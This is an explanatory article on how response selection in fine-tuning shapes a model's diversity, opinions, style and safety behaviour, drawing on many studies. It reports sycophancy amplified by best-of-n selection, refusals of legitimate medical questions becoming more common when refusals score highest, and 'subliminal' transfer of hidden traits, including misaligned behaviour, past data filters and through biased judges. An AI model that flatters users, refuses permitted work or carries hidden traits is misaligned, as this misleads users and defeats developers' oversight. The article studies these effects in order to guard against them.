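Diverse data helped most on problems that the model could solve occasionally but not reliably. In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, GROOT raised pass@64 on LiveCodeBench's medium problems from 57.7% to 65.4% and on its hard problems from 20.0% to 28.0%. It made no difference on the easy problems, where the original model already reached 97.7%. It also helped little on OJBench's hard problems, which were far beyond the model's ability, raising pass@64 only from 2.0% to 2.4%.

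The measured gain from diverse training also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose diverse training raises the success rate on a problem from 2% to 4% per attempt. The gain is two points with one attempt, about 25 points with 34 attempts, and less than one point with 256, when both models almost always succeed at least once. A large gain in pass@64 can therefore accompany a very small gain in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why the gap between their models widened as attempts increased.

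The extra coverage only helps a user who can recognise the correct attempt. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (Yue and Qu, 2026) tested a model trained for diversity. It was right 24.2% of the time on a single attempt, and at least one of 16 attempts was right on 68.9% of problems. When a trained verifier helped choose among the 16 answers, accuracy was only 38.0%. Doubling the attempts from eight to 16 raised coverage by 8.6 percentage points but raised accuracy with the verifier by only 0.1.

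The method failed mainly when the correct answer was rare. It added up the verifier's scores for each distinct answer, which favored answers that appeared often. It picked the correct answer 4.9% of the time when that answer appeared once in 16 attempts, 13.5% when it appeared twice, and 75.6% when it appeared at least three times. Training that makes a rare approach appear once in 16 attempts would therefore add little for a user who relies on this kind of vote, though one correct attempt is enough for a programmer with reliable unit tests.

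## What does selection do to opinions, style and safety behaviour?

A developer can decide which responses to a mathematics problem to keep by checking the answers, but has no such check for a poem about the sea or a question about whether schools should set homework. Many responses to these prompts are acceptable, so the right target for fine-tuning may be a spread of them. The developer's selection rule determines the spread the model is trained on, even if nobody chose that spread deliberately.

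### A model that is split 70/30

Suppose a model defends view X in 70% of its responses to a contested question and view Y in the other 30%. A random subset keeps X at 70% on average, while keeping one response per view gives 50%. With best-of-8, X's share depends on the scores. If every X response scores slightly higher than every Y response, Y is kept only when all eight candidates defend it, so X's share is 1 − 0.3^8, or more than 99.99%. If every X response scores slightly lower, X's share is 0.7^8, or about 6%.

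Real scores overlap more than this. Suppose instead that each view's scores spread evenly over a range one point wide, and that one view's range sits 0.1 points above the other's. The reward model then prefers the favoured view in about 60% of random pairs. X's share of the kept responses would be:

| | Random subset | Best-of-8 | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X always scores higher | 70% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
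| X scores higher in 60% of pairs | 70% | 83% | 99.7% |
| X scores lower in 60% of pairs | 70% | 55% | 10% |
| X always scores lower | 70% | 6% | under 0.01% |

An exponential tilt is gentler when the score gap is tiny, but it can still turn a modest majority preference into a nearly uniform set of responses. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives an example in which 60% of annotators prefer direct responses and 40% prefer careful caveats. A standard reward model would score the direct responses higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If there were equal numbers of each type to start with, a tilt with β = 0.1 would make 98% of responses direct.

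A random subset isn't neutral either, because it preserves the model's existing split of opinions, which may reflect its training text more than public opinion. Keeping equal numbers of responses for each view gives a fringe view as much weight as a common one. A developer who wants some other mix has to specify it.

### Flattery

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derive how best-of-n changes the frequency of any trait. Let g(y) be 1 if response y has the trait and 0 otherwise, and let F(y) be its score percentile, as before. If scores never tie, then

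change in the trait's share = n · Cov(g, F^(n−1)),

where the covariance is over the original model's responses. A trait therefore spreads if it is over-represented near the top of the ranking, whether or not anyone meant to reward it.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies sycophancy, defined as agreeing with a user's false belief. For each prompt containing such a belief, public reward models scored 64 generated responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on prompts where correction scored higher, so an average over all prompts could hide both changes.

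Shapira and colleagues trace the problem to the human comparisons used to train the reward model. Raters may favour a response because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. The researchers suggest this is a reason to base feedback on explicit rules or another model's judgement, although a judging model can have its own biases.

### Preferences in style

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for several such biases. On grade-school mathematics, it compared wrong answers with correct answers of about 170 words and with padded versions of about 480 words. An older reward model gave higher scores to the padded versions. Several newer ones, which their developers had trained to avoid this bias, penalised padding so much that they sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

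All five reward models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time, even on questions they otherwise judged correctly. Fine-tuning on the responses they rate highest could therefore make a model sound more certain and more agreeable without making it more accurate.

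The size of the shift depends on how strongly the scores correlate with the trait. Fein and colleagues found that rewards correlated with the writing styles of particular language models, at about 0.1 on average and with absolute values between 0.2 and 0.4 for some. If scores and a trait are jointly normal, best-of-64 moves the trait by only 0.23 standard deviations when the correlation is 0.1, but by 0.94 when it is 0.4.

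*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) also reports preferences for bulleted lists and unnecessary jargon, alongside length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback greatly amplifies a slight skew towards length in the preference data. It also warns that correcting for length alone can make training favour related traits instead, such as flattery or confidence. Fein and colleagues reduced the length bias by removing one direction from a reward model's internal representation. The same technique did not work for flattery, because it also reduced agreement with users who were right.

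Reward models favour some groups' opinions too. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) compared seven of them with answers to US opinion surveys. The models differed in how closely they matched the public overall but ranked demographic groups in a fairly similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Switching reward models may therefore leave much of the bias in place. Prompting did not reliably steer them towards a chosen group's opinions.

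### Typicality bias

In the running example, the most common approach scored poorly, so mild best-of-n selection preserved variety. Human preferences may more often work the other way. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to prefer familiar, predictable text, which they call typicality bias. They model the reward as

r(y) = true quality + α · log m₀(y) + noise,

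where m₀ is again the original model and α is the strength of the bias.

In 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had judged equally correct, raters still tended to find the more probable response more helpful. The estimates of α from these pairs were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities, and both were clearly above zero. Part of this preference could reflect real quality that the correctness ratings missed, because familiar text may be easier to read.

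Among responses of equal true quality, an exponential tilt of strength β then gives

q(y) ∝ m₀(y)^(1 + α/β).

The exponent is above 1 whenever α is positive, so common responses become more common. If views X and Y were single responses of equal quality, X would rise from 70% to 84% with α = β, and to 99.4% with α = 5β. Under best-of-n, even a very small typicality bias could break the tie in X's favour.

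This explanation doesn't depend on the training effects described earlier. The reward itself favours responses that are already common, so even a perfect optimiser would narrow the model's responses. Collecting more preference data would only give a more precise estimate of this bias.

### Sameness within and across models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts. The average similarity between one model's responses to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, while random pairs of responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also produced similar ideas and sometimes identical phrases. Sampling from several models may therefore add less variety to a candidate pool than expected.

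Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that responses to the same prompt are bound to resemble one another. They found that 20–32% of pairs expressing different ideas also had similarity scores above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, which suggests that the effect is real but smaller than first reported. Neither study compared the models with people answering the same prompts.

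The reanalysis also confirms that one idea can dominate. Of 750 metaphors for time from 15 models, 80.5% compared it to a river, though the rest still included pickpockets, glaciers and candles.

These studies do not show how much of the sameness comes from selection, since the models may also share pretraining data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, come closer by following one model family, Olmo 3, through successive training stages. This table shows the change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety and averaged over 15 tasks:

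| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think version, which learned from two teacher models' responses, lost 78% of its variety on PRISM, a set of conversations about values and controversial topics. The RL-Zero models, trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, kept most of their variety but did not become better at writing stories, while stories from Think and Instruct beat the base model's more than 97% of the time.

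Karouzos and colleagues also measured how much of the loss of variety remained after they excluded wrong responses. On an instruction-following test, 83% remained, so most of the loss was among correct responses. On a programming test, only 38% remained, so removing errors can explain much of the loss there.

The variety of a model's responses depends more on the training data than on fine-tuning itself. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models started out more varied than their target, and that supervised fine-tuning could bring variety closer to the target whether it started too high or too low.

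### Narrow defaults and the ability to change

There are good reasons to want a narrow default. Users can rely on a model more easily if it behaves the same way each time, and the most common style may also be the one most people like. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, points out that the improvement is visible in a single response, but the loss of variety is visible only across many. Random variation also serves minority preferences poorly, since a user who prefers caveats gains little from receiving them in 40% of conversations.

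A narrow default is easiest to justify if users can override it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether users still can after one-sided training. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 on everyday dilemmas, each with two reasonable answers reflecting opposing values, such as individualism and collectivism. Every training answer came from the same side, much as it would if best-of-8 selection consistently favoured view X.

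The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at taking the other side when explicitly told to, including on topics that weren't in the training data. They usually could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. Their ability to take the other side lasted longer when they answered in their own words, but eventually declined there too.

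Some of the damage was reversible. The researchers trained the final Llama models to identify which answer expressed which view. Both recognition and the ability to follow instructions rose from near zero to over 90%, and the models largely kept their default. The two kinds of question had similar wording, which may have helped. Prompting can also recover variety from existing models. In *Verbalized Sampling*, asking for several responses with their probabilities restored about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when a model is used cannot fix the loss alone, but the change they tested was removing the model's written reasoning, not this kind of prompting.

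#### Setting the mix directly

Dierking and colleagues also propose letting the developer choose the mix of views. If reward optimisation alone would give view s a share p(s), and the developer's target is t(s), their solution gives

new share of s ∝ p(s)^(1−a) · t(s)^a,

where a runs from 0 (reward only) to 1 (target only). If reward alone would give X 97% and the target is 50%, setting a to 0.5 gives X 85%. Within each view, the reward still determines which responses the model favours.

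A developer with a fixed candidate pool could do something similar with quotas by sorting responses by view and keeping the highest-scoring ones within each. This requires a reliable way to label views, and someone still has to justify the target mix. The researchers have run only a preliminary test of their own implementation, in two settings. It moved the mix of views on one value towards its target, while reward training concentrated responses on one side of a different value.

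Developers can also write down the values they want to reward. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) trains three models with rewards based on written rubrics, using 2,000 questions on 25 political topics. It measures their political lean on a scale from −3 (liberal) to +3 (conservative). An explicit rubric is easier to inspect than a reward model's hidden preferences, but optimising for it strongly can still narrow the range of responses the trained model gives.

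### Removing unsafe responses or keeping the best

Removing unsafe responses changes the rest of the distribution much less than keeping the top-rated ones. Suppose that a model answers a legitimate question about medicines plainly 60% of the time, with a warning 25% of the time, and with a refusal 10% of the time. In the remaining 5%, it violates the developer's safety rules. The table gives the expected data from pools of eight:

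| Keep rule | Plain | Warning | Refusal | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subset | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Safety filter | 63% | 26% | 11% | 0% |
| Best-of-8, warnings score highest | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Best-of-8, refusals score highest | 3% | 40% | 57% | 0% |
| One of each kind, no filter | 36% | 32% | 20% | 12% |
| One of each kind after a filter | 40% | 36% | 23% | 0% |

Both best-of-8 rules rank violations last and almost eliminate them. They also change the model's tone or refusal rate, even though the plain answers were acceptable. In the second best-of-8 row, refusals score highest, followed by warnings and then plain answers. The safety filter doesn't change the ratios among these three acceptable kinds of response, but if it misclassified half of the plain answers as violations, refusals would rise from 11% to 15%.

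A developer might still want the larger change, for instance if a warning would prevent serious harm. Predictability also matters more for safety behaviour than for taste, since a 1% violation rate means 10,000 violations in a million responses.

#### Filtering before selecting for diversity

Without a filter, keeping one response of each kind raises the share of violations from 5% to 12%. With pools of 64, the share reaches 24%, because nearly every pool then contains a violation. Rules based on distance could raise the share further, since they tend to pick outliers.

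The filter should run before selection, because violations removed afterwards would already have taken places from acceptable responses. It also has to be strict, because diverse selection magnifies its mistakes, as it did with approach C. If the filter misses one violation in ten, keeping one response of each kind from pools of 64 raises the share of violations from 0.5% to 8%. A second check after selection can catch some of these, and the selected set is small enough for the developer to use a more expensive check, such as human review.

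### Traits that survive filtering

A filter can only remove what it detects in individual responses. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write number sequences. They removed any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned behaviour also passed from teacher to student through number sequences.

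Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, repeated the test with ordinary sentences. A teacher copy of GPT-4.1 nano, instructed to love one animal, paraphrased sentences about unrelated subjects. The researchers discarded paraphrases that mentioned the animal or changed the meaning, then trained another copy of the model on 10,000 of the rest. Preference for dolphins rose by 19 points and for eagles by 11, compared with training on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The effects for elephants and wolves were only two or three points, and the result for owls was not statistically significant.

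The student's preference for dolphins rose by 18 points even when the teacher that favoured dolphins paraphrased sentences insulting them.

This may happen because a filter keeps the teacher's proportions among the responses it accepts. Suppose the trait makes a teacher choose one of two equally faithful wordings 55% of the time instead of 50%. No single sentence looks suspicious, but over 10,000 examples the difference is ten times the standard error. A student could learn from many such small differences at once.

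Researchers do not yet agree on when this transfer happens. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training only a small set of added weights. But *The Balloon Effect* (2026) examines transfer in student models whose weights were all trained, so LoRA is an incomplete explanation. The evidence for transfer between different base models is mixed. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) also cites a finding that the trait disappears when the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) differs between training and testing.

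#### Traits passed on by the judge

A biased judge can pass on a trait even when an unbiased model writes every response. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral model wrote five number sequences per prompt, and a second copy of the model, instructed to love a particular animal, judged them. The researchers kept the sequence whose probability rose most under that instruction, which amounts to best-of-5 selection with a biased score.

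Fine-tuning on the kept sequences shifted the student's preference slightly. For cats, the gap between students trained on the judge's favourite sequences and those trained on its least favourite was about 11 times as large with DPO, which learns from both sets, as with fine-tuning on the kept sequences alone. A second round strengthened the effect in some cases. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that undesirable traits can also pass to a student through a judge's scores during GRPO.

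These results give developers a reason to test the sampler and the judge for unwanted traits, as well as read the selected responses. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model generated each dataset. Another defence, inoculation prompting, adds to the training examples the instruction that produces the trait, but the developer must already know which trait to look for. Further rounds of training may not remove a trait quickly. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) found that when a trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly in later generations.
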